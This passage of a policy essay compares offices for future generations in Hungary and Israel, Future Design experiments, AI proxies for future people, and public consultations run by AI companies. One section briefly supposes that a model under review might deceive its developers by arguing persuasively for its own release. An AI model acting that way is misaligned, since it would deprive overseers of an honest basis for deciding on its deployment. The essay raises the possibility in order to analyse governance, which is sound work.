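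He also had stronger powers. He could seek to suspend an official decision that looked illegal and might cause irreversible damage. He could tell a company to stop harming the environment and go to court if its answer did not satisfy him. He could appeal against environmental permits and ask the Constitutional Court to review a law.

In one case, the authorities had approved a power plant in the town of Szerencs, in the buffer zone of a World Heritage site known for its wine. After a civic organisation complained, the commissioner found that no authority had assessed the plant's effect on the site. Growing grass to fuel the plant would also threaten the traditional vineyards. The supervising authority rejected his recommendations, and a court sided with the authority. However, the culture ministry accepted his advice to prepare a law on World Heritage sites and involved him in drafting it.

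His advice sometimes achieved more than litigation. When a Budapest district planned denser housing beside a busy motorway, he issued a statement that the plan was incompatible with sustainable development. The district did not adopt the plan and commissioned an impact assessment.

By the end of 2009, the Hungarian office had received 422 complaints, opened 271 investigations and completed 97. Ministries did not always send the commissioner draft laws in time, and the government gave him none of the documents he needed to help shape Hungary's positions in the EU. A legal right to information is much less useful if officials can ignore it until after the decision is made.

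### From commissioner to deputy

In 2010 a new government led by Viktor Orbán won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to replace the constitution. The new constitution, which took effect on 1 January 2012, put a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights in place of the separate commissioners for civil rights, national minorities and future generations. The last two became deputies to the new commissioner.

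Parliament still elects the deputy for future generations by a two-thirds majority, but the deputy has to ask the chief commissioner to open an investigation or to go to the Constitutional Court. Nobody in the new system inherited the power to sue polluters or order them to stop. Fülöp had challenged the reorganisation in the Constitutional Court. His legal successor, the new chief commissioner, did not want to continue the case, and the court rejected it. Fülöp resigned in 2012, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, a page by the chief commissioner's office (AJBH).

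Sándor Fülöp says the original aim was to "totally eradicate" his office. In the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016), he credits hundreds of civic groups, religious organisations and some political parties with saving the deputy's post.

The weaker post has still had some influence. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that a provision allowing unlimited drilling of groundwater wells was unconstitutional, partly because it failed to protect a resource for future generations. The country's president had brought the case, and both he and the court used the deputy's arguments. The new constitution helped because, unlike the old one, it explicitly mentions future generations. Fülöp had campaigned for that change while he was losing his office.

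### Did their powers provoke their abolition?

Krajnyák thinks that Knesset members' fear of interference "certainly contributed" to the end of the Israeli commission, along with its cost. Her source is a work co-written by Shoham, the former commissioner, who may prefer to believe that members found him too powerful rather than useless. But Gal-On also said in 2006 that the coalition disliked Shoham's budget work, and an earlier study by Teschner, summarised by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, gives the same two reasons as Krajnyák.

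Some members thought the commissioner interfered too much, while others said they never heard from him. They could both be right, because the people managing the government's budget met him when they were trying to pass a bill quickly, but an ordinary member might never have needed his advice. Ordinary members would then have had no reason to defend him against the budget's managers, who had a reason to get rid of him.

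The office's powers explain less of what happened in Hungary. According to Krajnyák, Fülöp rarely used his strongest powers, because suing polluters came close to doing the environmental authorities' job for them. The reorganisation also demoted the commissioner for national minorities, so the office for future generations was not its only target. The government's explanatory notes gave no reason for such a large change. Legal scholars suggest that it was meant to prevent several commissioners from interpreting rights differently. That might justify a merger, but parliament chose to drop the power to sue when it could have passed it to the chief commissioner.

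Cost is a weak explanation in both countries. Shoham pointed out that the Knesset could hire his successor at a lower salary, and members who cared only about money could have done so. In Hungary, cost mattered more when parliament created the office. One party agreed to support it only after the others offered to abolish another official's post.

A change of government fits both cases better. Shoham told the 2010 committee that the effort to abolish his office began when Israel got a new prime minister and a new Speaker. Orbán's majority inherited an office that an earlier parliament had set up. New leaders have less reason to protect their predecessors' projects, whatever powers those projects have. President Trump twice disbanded the US working group on the social cost of carbon, which had no power to delay anything.

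Public support seems to have helped in Hungary, where it may have saved the deputy's post, but it was not enough in Israel. The student union and an umbrella body for environmental groups proposed a reformed commission there in 2010, and Levin told them he thought their version was worse than the existing law.

Finland's Committee for the Future, set up in 1993, was still operating when Krajnyák compared these offices thirty years later. It writes reports about long-term prospects and sends its views to other parliamentary committees, but it cannot investigate complaints or delay a law. Its survival is consistent with the idea that weak bodies last longer, but two facts about its membership could explain it equally well. Its 17 members are all members of parliament, often senior ones, so critics cannot dismiss them as unelected outsiders. Abolishing the committee would also take seats away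 from the parties that vote on its future.

New Zealand's environment commissioner is a better comparison because the commissioner is an outside official. The office, which dates from 1986, investigates and advises, and it has outlasted many governments. Canada has had a similar office inside its audit office since 1995. These cases make the link between an office's power and its abolition more plausible. But Krajnyák took her examples from a UN report on institutions that other countries might copy, which would probably leave out a weak office that closed quietly after two years.

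The power to delay probably makes an office more vulnerable, but two abolitions are too few to tell by how much, especially since both followed a change of government. Survival is also a poor measure of success. Byskov and Hyams cite the philosopher Simon Caney, who judges whether such bodies are effective separately from whether they tend to last. Shoham's office may have changed more laws in five years than an advisory committee does in thirty, though nobody has made that comparison.

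### A body that could delay an AI model

If a country created a body that could postpone the release of a frontier model while it examined the risks to non-users and future people, how long the body lasted would depend partly on its legal basis.

| What creates the body | Who could end it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own policy | The developer | At the next revision, often within months |
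| An executive order | The next president | In a day, as with the US working group on the social cost of carbon |
| An ordinary law | A majority in parliament, or whoever fills the post | When a term ends, as in Israel |
| A law that protects its head with a two-thirds majority | A government with two-thirds of the seats | Less than two years after an election, as in Hungary |

Parliament can repeal a law quickly. After the Israeli committee waived the waiting period on a Monday, members expected the first vote that Wednesday. A developer whose model was on hold would have strong reason to ask parliament to act as quickly. It would know how much each week of delay reduced its sales and its lead over competitors, but people whom the delay had saved from an epidemic would never know that it had.

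The simplest protection would be a rule that the head of the body stays in office until a successor takes over, so that nobody could close the body by leaving the post empty. The law could also keep existing holds on models in force if the body is abolished. Parliament could still override that rule, but it would have to vote openly to release a particular model.

A government might accept the power more readily if each delay had a fixed limit, such as 60 days with one extension for stated reasons, instead of Israel's open-ended "reasonable time". But a developer could wait out the delay, so the body would need test results from the first day. A permanent veto would give more protection against a dangerous model, but also give the developer and its political allies a stronger reason to abolish the body. If the body stopped one catastrophic release and then lost its powers, it would have been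 well worth creating, though it could not check the next model.

A body representing future people in AI risk assessment would need support from people alive today, because future people could not defend it. Hungary's commissioner took complaints from anyone, which gave local communities a practical reason to value an office for future generations. An AI body could win support the same way by investigating non-users' complaints about harm that existing models had caused.

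## Asking living people to speak as future people

Israel and Hungary each gave one official the job of speaking for future generations. In Future Design, a method from Japan, the organisers of a meeting give that job to some of the ordinary participants, asking them to imagine for the length of the meeting that they live several decades from now and to argue for what people will want then. The method needs no new law and costs almost nothing, so a developer could try it at its next release meeting.

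In *Beginning of Future Design*, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo traces the idea to a 2012 dinner in Massachusetts. He had suggested that some living people could negotiate on behalf of future ones. Another guest told him that the Iroquois, a confederacy of Native American nations, already considered decisions from the viewpoint of the seventh generation to come.

### A choice between $36 and $27

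Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and two colleagues tested the idea on 180 students at Kochi University of Technology in 2014 and published the results in 2017. The students formed 60 groups of three, arranged in 12 chains of five, and each group stood for a generation. Each group had ten minutes to choose between option A, worth about $36, and option B, worth about $27, and to agree how to share the money. Choosing A reduced both options by $9 for the next group, while choosing B left them unchanged.

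A group that chose A therefore gained $9 and cost every later group in its chain $9. Four groups in a row would earn $90 in total if they all chose A ($36, $27, $18 and $9) and $108 if they all chose B.

In 35 of the groups, one student drew a card that made her an "imaginary future person". She had to negotiate on behalf of the groups that came after hers, but her pay still came from her own group's money, so she earned less if she succeeded. Saijo wanted groups of three so that the other two could outvote her.

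*Future Design for Sustainable Nature and Societies* (Saijo, 2022) reports that 21 of 35 groups with an imaginary future person (60%) chose the sustainable option, B, compared with 7 of 25 groups without one (28%). The future person also seems to have persuaded others. By the end of the discussion, about 54% of her fellow group members favoured B, compared with 28% of students in the ordinary groups. The difference came mainly from groups in which at least one member tended to put their own interests first. When all three members were already inclined to share, about half the groups chose B with or without a future person.

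The 60 groups formed only 12 chains, and each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. Their decisions were therefore not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the number of groups suggests.

Later versions of the game produced larger effects. In Bangladesh, 85% of groups chose B when all three members took the role of future people. In Nepal, 85% chose B when groups had to leave a written explanation for the present and future generations, which suggests that having to explain a decision may work as well as role-play. Saijo co-wrote both studies and the original, so neither later study is an independent replication.

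Saijo also reports two approaches that hardly worked in experiments. One was giving children a vote. The other was the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks people to choose as if they did not know what their own position would be. In Bangladesh, the effect of imaginary future people differed greatly between cities and the countryside, so a result from one place may not hold in another.

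### Water charges in Yahaba

Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, has had a public water system since 1966, and its pipes are wearing out. Ritsuji Yoshioka, a town official, writes in an article for the Japan Economic Foundation that the town asked 1,000 people what they wanted from the service. The 954 who answered wanted lower charges, but also safe water that tasted good.

The town then invited residents to a series of workshops. They toured purification plants, tasted water and studied what would happen if the town put off repairs. As they learned more, they came to favour higher charges, and a proposal emerged to create a reserve fund by adding ¥200 to the fees.

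Participants in these workshops did not pretend to live in the future. Saijo saw the workshops on television in October 2014 and writes that they were "not FD [Future Design] itself". Yoshioka described them at a symposium the following month, according to Japan for Sustainability's *Yahaba Waterworks Supporters Workshop* (2015). The town held its first Future Design sessions in 2015.

The same residents later discussed the water service in the role of people living in 2060. They reviewed the whole fee structure and considered how to pay for replacing pipes every 70 years. Yahaba raised its water charges by 6% from 2018, with almost no opposition. The Future Design Research Center's *Future Design Declaration* attributes the increase to a Future Design session. But residents had already accepted higher charges after learning about the pipes, so the role-play can't be the only cause. It may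 have encouraged them to plan further ahead, as Yoshioka believes. He points out that ¥200 would have paid for only a few hundred metres of new pipe.

The town of Yahaba opened a Future Strategy Office in 2019 and used Future Design to write its next general plan. In that plan, 83% of the proposals came from participants speaking as imaginary future people. By 2023 officials were running the sessions without the researchers. This shows that a local government found the method useful enough to keep, but not whether the residents of 2060 will be better off.

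### How a binding vote saved a shared resource

*Cooperating with the future*, an experiment published in *Nature* in 2014, protected later groups without asking anyone to speak for them. Hauser, Rand and colleagues recruited Americans online and put them in groups of five. Each group received a pool of 100 units, which were worth money, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. Each group had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

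When members chose for themselves, 68% took a fair share of 10 units or fewer, but only 4 of 20 pools survived the first group and none lasted to a fourth group. In another 20 games, each of the five members voted on how much everyone should take and all received the median amount, and all 20 pools survived to the end.

Suppose three members want 10 units each and two want 20 each. If they choose freely, they take 70 in total and destroy the pool. If they vote and each member gets the median, which is 10, they take 50 and the pool refills.

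A rough calculation separates the effect of the voting rule from changes in behaviour. If everyone wants either 10 or 20 units, and 68% want 10, all five members of a random group will want 10 about 15% of the time (0.68^5), but at least three will about 81% of the time. The rule alone therefore accounts for most of the improvement. People also became more generous under the rule. With 88% voting for 10 or less, the chance of a majority doing so rises to about 99%. Hauser and colleagues suggest that people were more generous because they no longer feared being the only ones to make a sacrifice.

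Voting protected the pool far less well when it didn't bind everyone. In a third version, three members followed the median of their own votes while the other two took what they liked. In simulations of 15 generations based on the participants' decisions, 1.5% of these pools survived, compared with 84% when all five members were bound. An agreement among three of five frontier developers could fail in the same way if either of the other two could cause the catastrophe alone. If each developer adds separately to the risk, an agreement among three would still remove some of it.

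The result of a median vote also depends on who votes. Voting protected later groups because most participants were willing to share. If most had been selfish, it would have bound everyone to empty the pool. Executives of competing AI companies, voting on how fast to release models, might vote selfishly. Voting also worked less well as the sacrifice grew. For each 10-unit cut in what a group could safely take, the chance that a pool survived fell by about 15 percentage points.

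The Japanese and American experiments used different games, so their success rates are not comparable. But role-play did not restrict the final choice, and 14 of the 35 groups with someone playing a future person still took the larger sum. A developer could likewise hear a moving speech from someone speaking as a person in 2060 and still release the model. Role-play is more useful for persuading people to adopt a limit, while a binding rule is more useful for ensuring they keep to it when they could profit from breaking it.

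### What a game leaves out

The sums in both experiments were small. Choosing B cost the Japanese students about $3 each, and the Americans could earn a bonus of at most $1. Hauser and colleagues cite studies in which people were about as cooperative with stakes roughly ten times higher, but those stakes are still small compared with an executive's. An executive who argues for delaying a model may be giving up a large part of her wealth and her company's lead.

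Participants may also have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Kamijo's team acknowledged that Japanese students taking instructions from professors might feel strong pressure to play the part well. The same problem affects a recent survey about water services by Fuchigami, Ikenaga and colleagues. As The University of Osaka (2025) explains, residents answered questions such as how large a price rise they would accept, read about Future Design, then answered again as people living in 2050. Anyone asked the same questions twice in this way can guess how the answers are supposed to change. A comparison group that read more about the pipes before answering again would help separate the effect of role-play from that of information, which Yahaba's experience suggests is important.

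An even bigger difference from real decisions is that the students knew that later groups wanted more money and exactly how much each choice would cost them. The experiment therefore tested whether people would defend known interests, but not whether they could work out what those interests were. Byskov and Hyams want representatives to have relevant experience, which drawing a card doesn't provide, as well as the right motives.

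Without a payoff table, people tend to project their own tastes onto future people. In Yahaba, participants speaking as residents of 2060 proposed a park based on a story by Kenji Miyazawa, a children's author whom residents love today. In Matsumoto, people discussing a new city hall as themselves wanted more service counters and parking, while those speaking as future residents wanted a compact, networked building because they expected the population to fall and AI and self-driving cars to spread. That is sensible planning, but it relies on today's forecasts and could misjudge what future people will need if those forecasts are wrong.

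Saijo prepares people for the role with an exercise called "past design," in which they advise an earlier generation about a decision it faced, such as how the music industry should respond when CDs replaced vinyl. At the time, people worried that CDs would be easy to copy, and few could have foreseen online music or the return of vinyl. The exercise could also test how well living people speak for future people. Researchers could find old records in which people described what later generations would need, then ask those generations whether they agree.

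For a frontier model, some of the people playing the role should probably be those who make the decision. *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply* (Hara, Ikenaga and colleagues) describes a trial of Future Design with a Japanese city's policymakers. A developer could ask two members of its release committee, and two outsiders with no shares in the company, to argue as survivors of an epidemic in 2060. It could also borrow from the Nepal experiment by recording the committee's reasons for later generations to read. These steps would make it harder to leave the long-term harm out of the discussion, though they would not make the committee's forecasts more accurate.

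### Letting an AI system play the part

An AI system could take the role instead of a person. It could read far more forecasts than a volunteer could and would have no salary to protect. Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024), in *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, propose using AI to speak for future generations and for nature. They separate the right to speak from the right to decide, which gives four possible roles. In a release decision, these might look as follows:

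| Role | Can speak | Can decide | Possible use before a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | No | No | Sets aside time on the agenda for harm to future people |
| Consultant | Yes | No | Writes objections that the committee must consider |
| Optimizer | No | Yes | Chooses among options using criteria that people have set |
| Collaborator | Yes | Yes | Argues its case and votes on the release |

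Scheuermann and Aristidou warn that giving AI a right to decide raises difficult questions about moral and legal responsibility. They want experts to check what the AI produces, and they want its makers to disclose where its training data came from. Their article is a proposal and does not test whether an AI can represent future people well.

The closest evidence comes from AI systems that stand in for living people. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) describes training language models to act for individuals in group decisions. The method was intended for simulations, and the paper did not recommend using the models in place of accountable humans. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. In one method from *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), an agent interviews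 a person and then drafts a policy on its own. The study asks participants how far they trust such agents to represent individuals, communities and organisations.

Living people can tell researchers when an AI representative has misrepresented them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) points out that most studies judge these representatives by how closely they match what people say they want. This treats the AI as a delegate, which follows instructions, rather than a trustee, which acts in people's interests even when they would choose differently. An AI speaking for someone born in 2090 can only be a trustee, because that person has given no instructions. Researchers also can't use the usual test of accuracy, because they have no stated preferences to compare the AI with.

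Researchers could partly test this by training a model only on text written before 1975, asking it what people in the 2020s would want from decisions made at that time, and comparing its answers with what people now say. A current model wouldn't work because its training data includes what happened after 1975. Good results would still be only modest evidence that a model can predict what people in 2090 will want, especially if AI changes people's lives more than anything did between 1975 and today.

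Letting one AI voice speak for everyone yet to be born would also be a mistake. *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, points out that different generations will have different priorities and that people within each generation will disagree. Someone living in 2060 with an illness that a new model could help cure might want the model released early, while someone who lost her family in an engineered epidemic would not. An AI could easily present both views, and the committee would then have to weigh them openly.

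### When the developer supplies the voice

A developer that used its own model to answer as future people would be choosing the representative of the people it puts at risk. It selects the training data, shapes the model's character and writes the instructions for the role. It could also run the model 50 times and show the committee the mildest answer. Even if everyone acted honestly, the result could favor the company, because training a model to reflect its developer's outlook may also make its answers reflect the developer's view of which risks are acceptable.

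Researchers can measure a model's attitude to future people. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of how AI assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble, includes a scoring guide for whether a model's answers favour future-focused or present-focused positions. If training can shift that score, whoever controls the training has some control over how forcefully a model objects when it speaks for future people.

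The problem is worse when the model itself is the danger under review. If a committee wants to know whether a model might deceive its developers, it can't rely on that model, or a closely related one, to speak for the potential victims. A deceptive model could argue persuasively that people in 2060 would be grateful for its release.

An outside body could reduce these problems by choosing a model from another company, writing the instructions before anyone sees the test results, and publishing every answer. Using several companies' models would also help, though agreement among them would be weaker evidence than it seemed, because they are trained on much of the same text. Another company's model might also have been trained to favour fast development.

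The essay on the APA's blog describes a view that when people cannot approve their representative, the representative's standing can come from the audience that accepts it, such as a court or an international organisation. On that view, a regulator's acceptance of an AI proxy would count for more than the developer's. Even then, consultant is the safest of the four roles. The AI would draft the objections, and a named person from outside the company would decide which to press and be accountable for any left out.

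## Public consultations run by AI companies

People who will be born in 2090 cannot correct an AI system that speaks for them today, but developers can ask living people what they want. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each consulted the public about AI since 2023, with samples ranging from a few hundred people to more than 80,000.

### How 1,002 Americans wrote a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public participation in technology, asked members of the public to write a constitution for a model. A constitution here is a list of principles that a developer uses in training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

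A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. People who had read about chatbots but never used one could still take part, so the sample probably included some non-users, though not those who knew least about AI.

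Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and proposals that this kind of training could not carry out, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

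To choose among these, software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement backed by 90% of each group scores 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9). A statement backed by 95% of the first group and 60% of the second scores only 0.57, even if the first group is twice as large and 83% of all participants therefore support it. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a statement needed support from at least about 72% of each group to be included.

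*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the results but cautions that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring stops the larger group from overruling the smaller one, but a minority too small to form its own group can lose every vote.

The researchers reworded the statements as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In training, the model compared pairs of answers against these instructions and learned to produce answers that fitted them better. The researchers trained a second model on Anthropic's constitution and kept everything else the same, so they could attribute any difference between the models to the principles.

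| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The public model was also less biased in all nine categories of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out information. Disability was among the categories that improved most, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility.

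The ratings come from people who compared two models' answers side by side. A 22-point gap means the model trained on Anthropic's constitution would win about 53% of comparisons on harmlessness. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, but it means public input did not make the model better on every measure of harm.

Anthropic built this model for research. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, the company said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its products. In January 2026 it published a new constitution. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team produced it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, but not from the public.

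### OpenAI's grants and its survey

OpenAI began by funding experiments by outside teams, choosing ten from nearly 1,000 applicants to its 2023 Democratic Inputs to AI programme. One team brought together the think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, and asked about 1,000 people what should matter most in governing AI.

*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) recruited people through newsletters, social media and personal contacts. The participants were far from a cross-section of the world. In the international group, 52% were from the UK and about half worked in or around AI.

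These participants largely agreed on broad priorities, with at least 70% agreement on 307 of 389 statements. A separate group of young people discussed how AI should handle regional and cultural differences, and reached that level of agreement on only 2 of 51 statements. The comparison is rough because the groups were different, but it suggests that people who all want safe AI might still disagree about specific limits.

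vTaiwan's consultations normally lead to a decision by Taiwan's parliament. This one had no decision at the end of it, and Devine and colleagues urged OpenAI to connect future deliberations to outcomes that participants care about. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could do.

OpenAI then ran pilot studies on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that the studies, which involved about 1,000 people, had informed some changes but did not yet reflect a broad range of views.

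A second exercise followed that August. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person looked at 5 to 20 requests that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with those of participants about 80% of the time. OpenAI had already trained that model on data about human preferences, which may have raised the figure.

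Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI decided in an internal review which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company revised its guidance on political content but did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for caution. Participants had ranked answers to one request at a time, and did not have to consider that allowing those answers might also let someone manipulate voters on a large scale. Most of the targets would be non-users, so OpenAI's staff were considering people the survey had left out. If a consultation covers only what happens between a user and a chatbot, following its results could make non-users worse off.

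### Meta's weekend forums

Meta gave participants more time to learn and argue before they answered. It has run its Community Forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab since 2022, first on climate misinformation and on harassment in virtual worlds, then on AI.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) reports on Meta's first forum about generative AI, held in October 2023. The polling firm YouGov recruited samples in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, which Meta had selected. Over a weekend, 1,545 people studied arguments for and against 38 proposals, discussed them in small video groups and questioned experts. The proposals covered questions such as how human a chatbot should seem and whether it may discuss topics that some people find offensive. A comparison group of 1,108 people answered the surveys without taking part in the discussions.

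About 40% of the participants, roughly 600 people, had never used ChatGPT. Where their views differed from users', they were generally more cautious, and they were much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. The two groups' views mostly became more similar during the forum.

Some non-users had also become users by then. Among the Americans, the share who had tried a chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%. The convergence may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the product rather than the arguments people heard. A developer that wants to know what non-users think should record their views before introducing them to its technology.

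Two later forums were about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The 2024 forum involved 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* involved 503 people in India and the United States, and companies including Microsoft and Cohere helped organise it.

Another forum, in November 2025, dealt more directly with non-users because it covered AI glasses that can record passers-by. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 55% to 73% among the 319 American participants. Many worried about recording people who did not want to be recorded. Even so, 68% thought wearers should decide how to use the glasses in public, guided by social norms.

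The organisers then put the same proposals to participants in a scenario set ten years later, when many people would wear such glasses. The answers hardly changed. Participants were giving their own present opinions about that future because, unlike Future Design, the exercise did not ask them to speak as people living then.

In its overview of the forums, Meta names one product change, a tool called mute assist that automatically detects speech in virtual worlds. The tool came from the forum on harassment, which was held before the forums on AI. Meta also says the results can take time to influence its decisions.

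### Which non-users had a say?

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an AI interviewer, and within a week 80,508 people in 159 countries had done so. The main questions, listed in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, were what people would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had taken a step towards that, and how AI's development might go against their values. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

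Anthropic interviewed only account holders, so a larger sample would still have excluded non-users. Only about 2,000 participants, or 2.5%, lived in sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly 15% of the world's population. Anthropic announced follow-up research on well-being and the economy, but did not name any model or policy change that resulted from the interviews.

At about the same time, Anthropic ran its first survey of the general public, using YouGov to question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, including people who do not use AI (Anthropic, 2026). Among non-users, 70% worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who use AI at work every day. The heaviest users, about 6% of Americans, were much less likely to say that AI development should slow down or stop. A developer that consults only its users will probably underestimate how much caution the public wants.

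The Collective Intelligence Project, which is not an AI company, has run comparable consultations, called Global Dialogues, since 2024. Each round asks roughly 1,000 people in dozens of countries about AI, and participants can vote on one another's written answers. Participants do not need an account with any particular developer, so non-users can take part if they are online. The organisers can also repeat a question that a company would prefer not to ask.

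The project has close ties to the industry, though. It worked with Anthropic on the 2023 constitution. It also advised the companies behind the forum on agents, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Saffron Huang, who helped lead the 2023 experiment for the project, later led the 81,000 interviews at Anthropic. These ties give the project more access than a complete outsider would have, but developers can still ignore its findings.

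| Sample | Exercise | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| One company's users | Anthropic's interviews, 80,508 people | None |
| Residents of one country | Collective Constitutional AI, 1,002 Americans | Probably some, but nobody unfamiliar with generative AI |
| Residents of one country | Meta's forum on AI glasses, 319 Americans | Probably many, since 58% used no AI for work or school |
| Residents of one country | Anthropic's public survey, 51,993 Americans | Included |
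| Several countries | *Recursive Public*, about 1,000 people | Open to them, but half the international group worked in or around AI |
| Several countries | Meta's 2023 forum, 1,545 people | About 40% |
| Several countries | OpenAI's 2025 survey, about 1,000 people | Varied levels of AI use, English readers only |
| Many countries | Global Dialogues, about 1,000 people a round | Included if they are online |

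Several exercises therefore reached non-users, and Meta's reached some in countries far from any frontier developer. None reached people without internet access unless the organisers provided it, as Meta says it does when participants need it. No exercise in the table included future people, and no change in recruitment could add them. A survey can ask people how much they care about later generations, but it still records only the opinions of people alive today.

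### How much risk would people accept?

None of the company exercises asked people how likely a catastrophe would have to be before a developer should hold back a model. The Global Dialogues have also mostly dealt with hopes, fears, trust and people's relationships with AI.

Anthropic's public survey came closest to measuring the public's risk tolerance. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44% of respondents put prioritising safety over growth among their top three choices, and 27% chose slowing development for safety. But a developer can't derive a risk tolerance from these answers, because a person who wants more emphasis on safety might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe or reject a 1 in a million chance.

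Survey results on how worried people are about AI vary widely, largely because the questions differ. When Anthropic's interviewer asked an open question about concerns, only 6.7% of interviewees raised existential risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in September 2026, 73% of Americans who were asked directly were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Some of the gap comes from comparing Claude users with the American public, but people can also fear extinction without mentioning it in a conversation about what they want from AI.

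If the constitution leads the model to refuse help with a weapon, misuse becomes less likely. The developer must still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, since someone may trick the model or steal a copy and remove its safeguards. Knowing that the public prefers respectful and unbiased answers isn't enough to decide this. The tone and fairness of answers also matter mostly to people who talk to the model, while the chance of an epidemic matters to everyone.

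Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address public input into governance decisions. They warn that their work could do harm if it distracted from such input or if people treated the method as fully suitable for it.

Asking the public about risk tolerance would be harder than asking how an AI model should behave. Few people have a settled view on the difference between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, so a weekend with briefings and experts would work better than a ten-minute survey. Participants could compare the danger with risks that governments already limit, such as a large release of radiation from a reactor, and discuss what benefits would justify accepting more. The developer should publish the full range of answers as well as the average, because people who would accept almost no risk cannot opt out of a model's release.

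### Does the company have to listen?

Companies set the terms of most of these exercises. Meta chose the countries, OpenAI chose the requests participants saw, and staff at each company decided what to do with the answers. Landemore, who wants AI companies to help run a global consultation, argues that Anthropic has shown that public input works and lacks only the will to use it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution supports her argument, as do the companies' safety frameworks, which include almost no public input on risk tolerance.

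The consultations were more than publicity. Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, and the one trained on the public's principles showed measurably less bias. One of those principles later became part of a commercial product. OpenAI published participants' answers and acknowledged rejecting some of their proposals, so outsiders can compare what people asked for with what the company did. OpenAI did this voluntarily and could stop at any time, whereas Welsh public bodies have a legal duty to explain why they reject the commissioner's recommendations.

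However, all these changes required little sacrifice from the companies. The public constitution barely reduced the model's ability, and a speech detector does not delay a launch. Nobody has yet seen a frontier developer act on the result of a public consultation when doing so would cost it months of sales.

A developer could ask the public to set a limit on catastrophic risk before it knows whether its next model will exceed that limit. An outside body could write the questions and choose the sample, including people in countries where the company has few customers. The developer would promise beforehand to publish its reasons if it exceeded the limit. More people might believe the results if the developer gave up control of the process, since only 15% of Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts.

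## Citizens' assemblies on climate and AI

A citizens' assembly can give people months to think about AI, whereas company consultations have given them a few minutes or a weekend. Governments have used assemblies for questions that elected politicians struggled to settle, such as abortion in Ireland and climate policy in France. A few organisers have now tried the method on AI.

### How an assembly works

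The organisers first invite thousands of people at random. From those who accept, they draw a smaller group that matches the population in age, sex, education, region and similar characteristics. People can refuse, so the members tend to be more interested in the subject than average, but nobody can buy or lobby for a place.

Members then hear from specialists and interest groups who disagree with one another. They question these witnesses and discuss the answers in small groups, where facilitators stop confident speakers from dominating. Finally they draft recommendations and vote on them. The government or parliament that receives the recommendations is usually free to ignore them.

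### France's 150 citizens

In November 2018, Yellow Vest protesters began occupying roundabouts across France, partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. In April 2019, President Emmanuel Macron announced a Citizens' Convention for Climate. He promised to submit its proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to the officials who could carry them out. The prime minister asked its members how France could cut its emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice".

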